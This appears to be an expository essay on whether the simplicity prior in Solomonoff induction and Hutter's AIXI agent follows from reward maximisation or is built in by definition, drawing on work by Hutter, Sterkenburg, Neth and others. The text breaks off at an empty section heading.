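# Simplicity and Reward in Universal Induction and Reinforcement Learning

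## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn from reward. An agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. Its only task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Universal induction goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed a general method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could produce, giving more weight to shorter programs. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the two in a formal agent called AIXI, the standard idealised model of a learner that can face any computable world.

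AIXI's goal is to maximise reward, and simplicity is not part of that goal. Yet in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defines the agent's choice of action by considering every program that might be generating its experience, working out the expected reward under each, and multiplying it by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes the same agent as maximising expected reward and, before it has seen anything, treating simpler environments as exponentially more likely. The question is whether this assumption about simpler environments follows from the goal of maximising reward or was added separately.

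Simplicity and reward could be linked in three ways. The link holds *by definition* if someone wrote simplicity into the agent or into the score that ranks agents. A designer could then swap in other weights, and the preference for short programs would vanish while the agent went on maximising reward as before. The link holds *by consequence* if a proof starts from the pursuit of reward, assumes nothing about simplicity, and shows that any agent without a preference for simple hypotheses loses reward. It holds *by correlation* if simplicity and reward go together only under certain conditions, such as a kind of task or a way of training. A link by definition can be mistaken for a consequence, because a seemingly neutral premise, such as the choice of a programming language, can introduce simplicity into a proof.

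### Hypotheses as programs

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives two Python programs that could explain them. One is a two-line loop that prints 0 forever. The other is six lines long and uses a counter to print ten zeros and then ones forever. Both fit the data, but their eleventh digits differ. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. When the hypotheses are programs, "simpler" can mean "shorter".

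A hypothesis can be a program that computes probabilities for what comes next, such as one half for each face of a fair coin. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) therefore uses "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" to mean essentially the same thing, which is anything that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the earlier ones.

Program length depends on the language, so a theorist has to choose one. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of an idealised computer, which applies a set of rules to an unlimited tape. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other if its input includes a description of that machine. The theorist picks one universal machine, called the reference machine, U, to measure program lengths, which amounts to picking a programming language.

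The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x. With ℓ(p) for the length of program p in bits:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the random number needs a program that contains all its digits, which take up roughly 3,300 bits. (The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short too, but it fits a huge number of numbers and so doesn't specify any one of them.) Most strings are like the random number. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

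K has a severe drawback, which Hutter concedes, in that no algorithm can compute it. Running more programs for longer can find shorter descriptions and so lower an estimate of K towards its true value, but there is no general way to know when the estimate has reached it.

### From lengths to probabilities

The obvious way to turn lengths into probabilities is to give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, but these weights have an infinite total if every binary string counts as a program. The two one-bit strings have weight 1/2 each, the four two-bit strings have weight 1/4 each, and so on, so each length adds 1 to the total.

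A prefix-free code removes the problem. In such a code, no codeword is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader of the stream 110010 can cut it into 110, 0 and 10 without separators. The weights of the four codewords are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. The Kraft inequality is the fact that for any prefix-free code, the sum of 2^−ℓ over the codewords is at most 1, where ℓ is a codeword's length in bits. The chance that an endless run of fair coin flips, read as bits, opens with a given codeword is 2^−ℓ. Since no codeword begins another, no run can open with two of them, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1.

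For this reason, K is defined here using only programs from a prefix-free set. Each program has to mark where it ends, for instance by beginning with its own length, which makes it slightly longer. Hutter's paper gives a bound under which K(x) exceeds the length of x by at most about twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant. For a string of a million bits, the logarithmic term is about 40 bits.

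Weights that sum to at most 1 can serve as a prior. The prior weight w of a hypothesis is the probability it gets before any data. The choice Rathmanner and Hutter defend is w = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the complexity of the environment ν. A weighted sum over all the environments in the class gives the probability of the data x as a whole:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to x, and ξ is the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the weight of a hypothesis after the data, is w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x). The table shows this calculation for three hypotheses about the ten zeros, using invented program lengths and leaving out every other hypothesis.

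| Hypothesis | Program length | Prior weight | Probability it gives to ten zeros | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros forever | 10 bits | 2^−10 | 1 | 98.1% |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 16 bits | 2^−16 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Fair coin | 8 bits | 2^−8 | 2^−10 | 0.4% |

The coin hypothesis has the shortest program, so it starts with the highest probability. After ten zeros in a row it has the lowest, because a coin is unlikely to produce that run. The odds between the other two hypotheses are 64 to 1 both before and after the data. Both assign the data probability 1, and Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds between hypotheses that fit equally well, so any preference between them has to come from the prior. If the next digit is a 1, the probability of "zeros forever" falls to zero, however short its program.

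### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's own construction reaches almost the same place without putting K into the formula. Feed the reference machine random bits, one coin flip at a time, and ask how likely its output is to start with x. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^−ℓ(p), so the answer is a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all minimal programs p that make U print a string starting with x

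A program is "minimal" if it would no longer print x with any bits cut from its end. The machine is monotone, meaning that it reads its input from left to right and never erases what it has printed. Neth points out that a string can have a high probability either because it has a short program or because it has many programs. The shortest program contributes one term to the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−K(x). Strictly, M is a "semimeasure", whose values can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop printing and their probability is not assigned to any longer string.

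Rathmanner and Hutter derive the formula from indifference. Suppose every program of exactly 20 bits has the same probability, 1/2^20. If a 5-bit program already does the job, the remaining 15 bits are padding and can be filled in 2^15 ways, so the program's share is 2^15/2^20, or 1/32. A 12-bit program has only 2^8 paddings and a share of 1/4,096. Shorter programs therefore get larger shares even though all 20-bit programs start out equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

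The choice of what to be indifferent about matters, though. If every *output* string were equally probable, the eleventh digit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first ten were. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from this contrast: assuming that a random program generated the world implies regularity, while assuming that the history itself is random does not. One predicts from M by taking ratios, such as M(x followed by 0) divided by M(x), and Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

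### How much depends on the machine

Everything so far depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Let U′ be a second universal machine. Because U′ is universal, it can run an interpreter for U, so any program for U also works on U′ if the interpreter is placed in front of it. K measured on U′ is therefore at most K measured on U plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument works in the other direction. So changing the machine changes K by at most a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on the string.

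For long data this guarantee is useful. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that for two fixed machines the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows. For short data the guarantee may not be useful, because c can be arbitrarily large. For example, we can build a machine U′ around a random string s of a million bits. If the first bit of input is 0, U′ prints s and stops. If the first bit is 1, U′ passes the rest of the input to U. U′ is universal, since every program for U runs on it with one extra bit. But the complexity of s is 1 on U′ and about a million on U. The constant must be at least as large as this difference, so it is far larger than the length of either of Neth's short programs, and a long enough s would make it exceed any given length.

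On U′, the prior gives the string s weight 1/2 and leaves the other half for everything else. The order of two hypotheses by simplicity is guaranteed to be the same on two machines only when the hypotheses' complexities differ by more than 2c, and below that it can flip. Sterkenburg writes that if the string is fixed before the machines are chosen, the difference between its complexities on the two machines "can be literally anything".

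Neth illustrates the problem with a language whose primitive operations make the program for "ten zeros, then ones" shorter than the program for "zeros forever". Someone who measured simplicity in that language would expect a 1 after seeing ten zeros. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

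Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as "more of a philosophical nuisance", confined to machines designed to cause problems. Nobody would hard-code a million random bits into a computer without having seen them first. They propose to admit only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They grant that no such agreement exists and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference is circular. Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice even if its effect vanishes in the limit. The invariance theorem covers only complexity and prediction. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) report that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI.

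### Actions and rewards

The hypotheses so far have been used only for prediction. Hutter's model adds an agent that acts. In each time cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of these actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and an environment determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history and the agent's action. An environment differs from the sequences above only in that it responds to what the agent does.

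The agent tries to maximize its total reward, and Hutter uses chess to show why. If each cycle is one move, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 at all other times, an agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. But a sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so researchers commonly discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Genewein and colleagues observe that no single discounting scheme is the right one, so someone has to choose. The value V of a policy in an environment is the total discounted reward it collects there on average.

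When the agent does not know its environment, it can take the average over the mixture. The value of a policy π in ξ is then the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

In a toy example, an agent may pull one of two levers, once, in one of two possible environments. Environment A has a 10-bit program, and there the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Environment B has a 13-bit program, and there the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 5. Weights of 2^−length favour A by 8 to 1, so the left lever scores 8 × 1 = 8, the right lever scores 1 × 5 = 5, and the agent pulls left. With equal weights the scores are 1 and 5, and the agent pulls right. Both agents correctly maximise expected reward, but they weight the environments differently. If the right lever's reward in B were 9 instead of 5, the first agent would also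 pull right, because a large enough reward can outweigh a longer program.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI in two separate steps. It first allows w to be any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, and then selects the policy with the highest value.

### Three claims called Occam's razor

"Prefer the simpler hypothesis" is advice, and people who give it may have quite different reasons in mind.

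One idea is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. All three explain the position of the hands, but we believe the first because it is by far the simplest. In the formalism, this becomes the claim that a hypothesis's prior weight w should fall as its complexity K rises. This claim doesn't involve reward, so it would make just as much sense for an observer who never acted.

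Another reason is that simple hypotheses are better to act on. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) comes close to this in holding that simple explanations have a higher chance of leading to correct predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter add that only predictions matter from a utilitarian standpoint, since decisions rest on them and not on the models behind them. This is a separate claim from the claim that simple hypotheses are likelier to be true, as their medical example shows. A doctor thinks a patient has cancer with probability 10%. If missing a cancer has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.01, then ruling cancer out has an expected loss of 0.1, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.009. The doctor should therefore act on the cancer hypothesis even though it is probably false. So even if simple hypotheses are likelier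 to be true, we must also consider the stakes before concluding anything about reward.

The last reason is that simple hypotheses are easier to use. Rathmanner and Hutter think we need a preference for simplicity to get by at all in a world where everything has countless conceivable explanations. But ease of use is a different property from shortness. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes scientists who like elegant theories from those who like theories they can actually solve or compute, and K takes no account of running time. A short program for the digits of π may take a long time to reach a distant digit, while an enormous printed table would give it at once. For an agent short of time or memory, a hypothesis that is easy to compute can bring more reward, so reward can favour a kind of simplicity. This doesn't apply to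 AIXI, because the model assumes unlimited computing power and so gains nothing from keeping its hypotheses easy to compute.

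## Solomonoff's predictor: does simplicity explain why it succeeds?

Prediction is the easiest place to look for a link between simplicity and reward, because the only reward is accuracy. A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives a probability for 0 and for 1. Its predictions don't change what comes next, and the guarantees below can fail for an agent whose actions do. Solomonoff's predictor does extremely well at this task and favours short programs. The question is whether it does well because it favours them.

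### What a mixture guarantees

The usual score for accuracy is log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that then appeared, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is zero when p is 1, one bit when p is 1/2 and two bits when p is 1/4. The probability μ(x) that a predictor μ gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to successive bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on x is −log₂ μ(x). Minimising this loss is the same as maximising a reward equal to minus the loss.

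Now form the mixture ξ of any list of predictors μᵢ, with positive weights w(i). The mixture is a sum of terms w(i) · μᵢ(x), none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) · μᵢ(x)

This property is dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

The left side is the mixture's loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of member i. So the mixture loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than member i. Sterkenburg notes that this bound holds on every finite sequence, not just on average. It also doesn't depend on the number of predictions.

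With weights of 2^−K, the mixture loses at most K bits more than a predictor of complexity K. If the best predictor on the list has a complexity of 10 bits, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than it does, which is what anyone would lose by guessing ten fair coin flips. If the best predictor has a complexity of 100 bits, the limit is 100 bits. Over a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most 0.00001 bits per prediction in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

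The same reasoning limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a program of complexity K determines every bit of the sequence, and we always guess whichever bit the mixture gives the higher probability. Whenever we guess wrong, the mixture gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2 and so lost at least one bit. It can lose at most K bits over the whole sequence, so we make at most K mistakes.

Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, extends such limits to any bounded loss and gives a betting example. A dealer has two six-sided dice with faces painted black or white. The first die has two black faces and the second has four. The dealer chooses a die for each throw by a fixed rule, such as using the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets $5 back if it comes up. Someone who knew the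 rule would win two throws in three and make 33 cents a round on average. Hutter shows that a player who doesn't know the rule and relies on the universal mixture has a positive expected total after at most about 229 rounds per bit of K, the complexity of the process that generates the colours. That total would be positive within about 2,300 rounds if K were 10 bits, and within about 23,000 if K were 100 bits.

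So the player is guaranteed a profit sooner when the dealer's rule is simple, but this is because we chose the weights 2^−K. The derivation itself doesn't use program length. If we swap two of the weights, giving the 100-bit hypothesis 2^−10 and the 10-bit hypothesis 2^−100, every step still works, and the limits for the two hypotheses are swapped too.

### Are these the best weights?

Some weights give better limits than others, though, and a defender of Occam's razor can argue that the best ones favour simplicity. The limit for each hypothesis falls as its weight rises, so we would like to give every hypothesis a high weight. But the weights sum to at most 1, so we have to compromise.

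For a finite list of hypotheses, one natural compromise is to give them all equal weight, which has nothing to do with simplicity. With 1,024 hypotheses, equal weights limit the extra loss to 10 bits relative to every hypothesis, and any other weights raise the limit above 10 bits for at least one. In general, no predictor can do better. Hutter considers a list in which every possible run of n bits begins exactly one sequence. If n = 10, the list has 1,024 sequences, and any predictor that makes definite guesses will get the first ten bits of one of them all wrong.

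Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, because any positive number added up infinitely often exceeds 1. Here Hutter argues that 2^−K is the best compromise. He compares it with rival weights v that meet two conditions. They must be lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can produce better and better estimates of each weight from below, though it may never reveal how close they are. They must also have a short program. For any lower semicomputable v and any hypothesis ν,

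K(ν) ≤ −log₂ v(ν) + K(v) + c

where c is a constant. The left side is the limit on extra loss under the weights 2^−K, and −log₂ v(ν) is the limit under the rival weights. The other two terms are the same for every ν. So by using 2^−K we give up at most a fixed number of bits compared with the rival, whichever hypothesis turns out to be true.

The inequality holds because we can specify ν in two steps. We first describe the weights v. We then use them to build a code in which heavily weighted hypotheses get short codewords, and give the codeword for ν, which takes about −log₂ v(ν) bits. The shortest program for ν is at most a constant longer than this description. Suppose, for example, that a rival gives a 100-bit hypothesis the weight 1/32, which cuts the limit on extra loss from 100 bits to 5. K(v) must then be at least 95 bits, minus the constant, because the weights in effect already contain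 most of the information needed to specify the hypothesis.

This is the best argument that simplicity follows from minimising loss. Hutter points out that he derived the formula 2^−K rather than assuming it. But he also calls the result "more of a bootstrap argument". He had already used Occam's razor to justify considering only semicomputable environments, and he admitted only rivals with short programs. Without the restriction to short programs, the term K(v) can be arbitrarily large, and a guarantee "up to a constant" may allow a loss of a million bits.

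The comparison also leaves out some weights. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* favors weighting a hypothesis by the chance that random code produces it. The paper explains that these weights are probably not lower semicomputable, in which case the result does not show that 2^−K does as well as they do.

The result also concerns guaranteed limits on losses, not the losses themselves. For actual expected losses, Hutter proves that every choice of positive weights gives a Pareto-optimal predictor, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By construction, predictions based on the mixture have the lowest possible loss averaged over environments with the weights w. A predictor that did better in some environment and worse in none would have a lower average, which is impossible. Since the proof works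 for any positive weights, it gives no reason to choose the ones that favour short programs.

The best weights aren't unique, either. The universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses in Hutter's class. We could therefore put half of our weight on ξ and spread the other half so that some very long programs get far more than the shortest ones. By dominance, the new mixture loses at most one bit more than ξ, and hence at most K + 1 bits more than any hypothesis of complexity K. The weights 2^−K are still there, inside ξ, but the example shows that a predictor can have nearly the best loss bounds even though its own weights often rank a complex hypothesis above a simple one.

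### A razor from arithmetic alone

Another argument for simplicity uses only the fact that a prior's weights can't sum to more than 1. At most a thousand hypotheses can therefore have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and every hypothesis more complex than the most complex of these must have a weight below 1/1,000. The same argument works for a millionth or any other threshold. So if there are infinitely many hypotheses, every prior gives vanishing weight to almost all of them, and in particular to all sufficiently complex ones.

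This is true, but it supports only a very weak form of Occam's razor, because the threshold for "sufficiently complex" can be arbitrarily high. A prior could put half its weight on one hypothesis with a complexity of a million bits and only 2^−500 on "zeros forever", and the argument would still hold. For any two hypotheses, such as "zeros forever" and "ten zeros, then ones", the argument allows a prior to favour either by any margin, so it can't settle the choices that Occam's razor is meant to settle.

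The argument also works for any measure that puts only finitely many hypotheses at or below each level, not just program length. For example, if we translated every hypothesis into Latin and counted the letters, every prior would give vanishing weight to hypotheses with sufficiently long Latin descriptions. The same is true if we measure length in one of Neth's "gruesome" languages, in which the program for "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter one. The argument uses only the fact that probabilities sum to at most 1, so it holds whether or not anyone gains by predicting well.

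### Dominance without simplicity

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) rejects the popular argument for Occam's razor from Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he reconstructs from Li and Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. Predictors that come from feeding random programs to a universal machine favour sequences that the machine can compress. They are also reliable, meaning that they converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. The argument's conclusion is that a preference for simplicity therefore leads to the truth.

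His main tool is a representation theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. It relates two ways of making a predictor. The first is to feed fair coin flips to a universal machine, as in the formula for M. The second is to take a weighted mixture of all semicomputable hypotheses, using any positive weights that are themselves semicomputable. The theorem shows that using every universal machine in the first way yields exactly the same collection of predictors as using every allowed set of weights in the second.

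Sterkenburg can therefore restate the argument in terms of mixtures, without mentioning programs or their lengths. In this version, a predictor that favours compressible sequences is one that gives positive weight to all semicomputable hypotheses and no others, and calling it reliable means that it is reliable if one of those hypotheses is true. He writes that "We got out what we put in, after all," because the argument shows only that a predictor built on the assumption of a semicomputable source does well when that assumption is true.

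He calls this the assumption of "effectiveness". The assumption picks out the class of hypotheses in Solomonoff's theory, but the proof of reliability doesn't depend on it and works for any countable class with any positive weights. For instance, a mixture of fifty weather models will converge to the right probabilities if one of the fifty is right, and the length of the models doesn't explain why.

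In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg uses a more general version of the theorem, in which the random bits need not be fair. Suppose we feed the machine flips of a coin that comes up 1 nine times in ten. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 12%, while a program of five 0s has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the longer program is much more probable. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin gives exactly the same collection of predictors as the fair coin, though any one predictor will generally need a different machine for each coin. The link between shortness and probability therefore comes from how we chose to describe the predictor, and another description of the same predictor lacks it.

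The weights on the hypotheses are also partly a matter of description, since different weights can give the same predictions. In the discussion below *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, the post's author gives an example in which a third hypothesis is the half-and-half mixture of two others. Giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 produces the same predictions as giving the first two a weight of 1/2 each and leaving out the third. The author considers the prior 2^−K "ultimately arbitrary" for a similar reason, since any other lower semicomputable weights on the same class would give the same mixture up to a constant factor.

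However they are described, the predictors in this collection all dominate every semicomputable hypothesis, and the proof of reliability relies on this dominance. Sterkenburg concludes that universal dominance explains good prediction here, and adds, "It is not clear what Occam's razor adds to this answer." Of the three possible links, the one between dominance and the predictor's success is a proof, whereas the preference for short programs holds by definition, through our choice of the weights or of the coin and the machine.

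### Every prior is a simplicity prior in some code

Every predictor in the collection still favours short programs on some machine, but nearly the same is true of any prior, including one designed to favour complexity.

To see why, take a finite class of hypotheses and any prior P that gives each of them a positive probability. Assign to each hypothesis h a codeword of length

L(h) = −log₂ P(h), rounded up to a whole number

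Rounding up adds less than one bit, so 2^−L(h) is at most P(h) and more than half of P(h). The probabilities P(h) sum to 1, so the numbers 2^−L(h) sum to at most 1. By the Kraft inequality, as stated in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a prefix-free code with given codeword lengths exists if and only if the sum of 2^−length over the codewords is at most 1. So there is a prefix-free code in which each h has length L(h), and P is a simplicity prior relative to that code because P(h) is within a factor of two of 2^−L(h).

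The table applies this to the three hypotheses about the ten zeros, with invented probabilities that favour the longest program and penalise the shortest.

| Hypothesis | Original program length | Prior P | −log₂ P | Codeword | 2^−L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zeros, then ones | 16 bits | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Zeros forever | 10 bits | 0.3 | 1.74 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin | 8 bits | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1100 | 0.0625 |

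The new code reverses the order of the lengths, so the prior that favoured complexity now favours simplicity. We can build this code into a universal machine by putting a 0 in front of each of the three codewords and having the machine run ordinary programs only if they come after fifty 1s. The machine is still universal, and on it the three hypotheses have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

Hutter uses the same rounded lengths, which he calls a Shannon–Fano code, to interpret −log₂ w as the number of bits a predictor has to learn. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) uses the factor-of-two result to argue against Ockham's razor, since simplicity can't distinguish good priors from bad ones if every positive prior on a finite class is a simplicity prior for some code. Sterkenburg similarly argues that every predictor, good or bad, corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths and so in a sense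 has some simplicity bias.

The result doesn't make every appeal to simplicity empty, because it relies on choosing the code after seeing the prior. Someone who fixes the reference machine first and then says that hypotheses with short programs deserve more weight is making a substantial claim that could be wrong. But they need a reason for choosing that machine, and Sterkenburg observes that arguments for a particular machine look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

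### What Hutter thinks we must assume

Reliability is about the long run, and a defender of simplicity could fairly say that we also care about how fast a predictor learns. A mixture that gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^−1,000,000 will eventually converge, but it may lose a million bits along the way. Perhaps simplicity matters because it makes the predictor learn faster.

Whether simplicity explains the predictor's success depends on which hypotheses tend to be true. Suppose hypothesis A is 10 bits long and hypothesis B is 13. Weights in proportion to 2^−length are 8/9 for A and 1/9 for B, so the limit on extra loss is 0.17 bits if A is true and 3.17 bits if B is true. If each is true half the time, the average limit is 1.67 bits, and equal weights would do better, with a limit of 1 bit in both cases. If A is true eight times in nine, the average limit drops to 0.50 bits, and the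 simplicity weights do better. In general, the average limit is lowest when the weights match the frequencies with which the hypotheses are true, so weights that favour short programs are best on average if short programs generate our data in the same proportions.

Hutter's position is close to this. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he calls Occam's razor probably the most important principle in science and gives two ways to defend it. We can simply accept it because it seems to work, or we can assume that simple rules govern the world. Under that assumption, he says, one can rigorously prove that Occam's razor is the best we can do "in a certain sense". So he does not claim to derive the razor from accuracy alone.

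He does believe the assumption. He points out that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity describe virtually everything we observe, and that both are short, computable theories. The universe might have messy corners that nobody has seen, but he would apply Occam's razor and assume it has none. He admits that this reasoning is "a little bit self referential".

Even if the universe as a whole is simple, the data that reach any one predictor may not be. Hutter illustrates this in the interview with a library of all possible 500-page books. A short program can print the whole library, so the library contains almost no information. But if we take only some of the books, we may need a lot of information to specify which ones. He thinks Earth is like such a selection, and that nobody could compress it into a couple of equations. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction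 without K-Complexity* argues that a hypothesis about what we will see next has to describe both the universe and our place in it. The extra loss then depends on the length of both descriptions, and the description of our place may be much longer than that of the universe.

### Predictors that we can actually run

All of these guarantees apply to predictors that no computer can run. Solomonoff's prior M is lower semicomputable, so an algorithm can approximate its values from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and Sterkenburg shows that these ratios are not semicomputable. An algorithm's estimates converge to the right ratio, but they may get worse along the way, and there is no general way to know when to stop.

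A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 with his diagonal argument. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, because this procedure is a program for it. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a rival that predicts the sequence with certainty loses none, so no fixed limit on the extra loss can hold. A computable predictor therefore can't dominate every computable hypothesis, however we choose its weights.

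Neth uses this argument to pose a dilemma for supporters of Solomonoff prediction, who have a standard reply to each of two objections. If someone objects that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, they reply that the priors for any two machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. If someone objects that nobody can compute the prior, they reply that we can use computable approximations, for example by limiting how long we search for short programs. Neth argues that supporters can't rely on both replies, because the approximations may never converge.

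Convergence requires the two priors to give probability zero to the same events. All Solomonoff priors do, since each dominates the others. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different priors can rule out different sequences. Neth's example is a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. It gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros, whereas another computable prior may give that run a probability of 1. If the data are all zeros, the first prior will always give the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second will always give it a probability of 1.

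In such cases, more data can increase the disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about two priors that disagree in this way about which events have probability zero. At least one of the priors must assign positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. If one approximation came from a natural machine and the other from a gruesome one, the difference between them might never disappear.

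The dilemma is a problem only for the claim that there is one universal prior which everyone can use. It doesn't affect subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of personal assumptions. Neth shows that approximations *need not* converge, but many pairs of them will. Supporters could also admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but then they would rule out some computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to rule out none.

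One objection is that the incomputable prior could still be our real opinion and the approximation only a tool for reporting it, as when we write 3.14 for π. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a person or a machine can hold an incomputable prior, since plausibly any physical system can represent and act on only computable priors.

Sterkenburg also questions what "approximation" means. For any computable prediction method, good or bad, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on running time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. So saying that a method approximates Solomonoff's predictor, as people sometimes say of neural networks, doesn't explain why it predicts well. Every computable method lacks universal dominance and will fail on some computable data. Its success depends on whether its inductive bias suits the data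 it meets. Sterkenburg therefore advises asking what a real learner's bias is and which kinds of data it suits.

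## AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI also chooses actions, which affect both its rewards and what it can observe. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a measure of intelligence on which AIXI has the highest possible score. The definition of this measure already favours simple hypotheses, so AIXI's score is not evidence that an agent earns more reward by favouring them.

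### AIXI's formula

Let a percept, e, be the observation and reward that arrive together in one cycle. If the agent lives for m cycles, then in cycle k Hutter has it take the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The symbols in round brackets show what each sum or maximum ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that makes the expression to its right largest. The last sum includes every program q that prints the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ.

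The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, so it is one hypothesis about the environment. The last sum adds the weights of only those programs that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one possible future. The result is proportional to the probability of that future. The square brackets contain the total reward the agent would collect in that future.

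The remaining terms are evaluated backwards from the last cycle. Each Σ averages over the possible percepts, and each max picks the action with the highest average. They alternate because the agent will have seen each percept by the time it chooses its next action. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be under either of two cups, and the agent gets one guess. A correct guess earns 1 if the agent guesses at once, or 0.9 if it looks under a cup first. Guessing at once is worth 0.5 on average. Looking first is worth 0.9, because the agent will then know where the prize is. AIXI therefore looks first, although the formula contains no separate bonus for exploring. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only while it expects the information to be useful.

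Program length appears only in the term 2^−ℓ(q). Hutter begins with an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, and its formula has those probabilities in place of the last sum. That agent maximises reward without Occam's razor because it has nothing to guess. He then replaces the true probabilities with the universal mixture to get AIXI. According to Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the rule for acting when the probabilities are known comes from Richard Bellman's decision theory. The idea of using a weighted mixture when they are unknown comes from Bayesians, and the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data comes from Epicurus. Ockham's principle is used only to choose the weights.

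We can change the weights and leave the rest of the formula alone. Hutter's 2003 paper describes a general version of AIXI that allows any class of environments and any mixture over it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the choice of prior separate, in a successor to AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. The paper first works out how such agents behave if one of their hypotheses is true, and then chooses the hypotheses and the prior. This prior also favours simple worlds. A world containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two dissimilar agents, so the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it.

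### Swapping the program lengths

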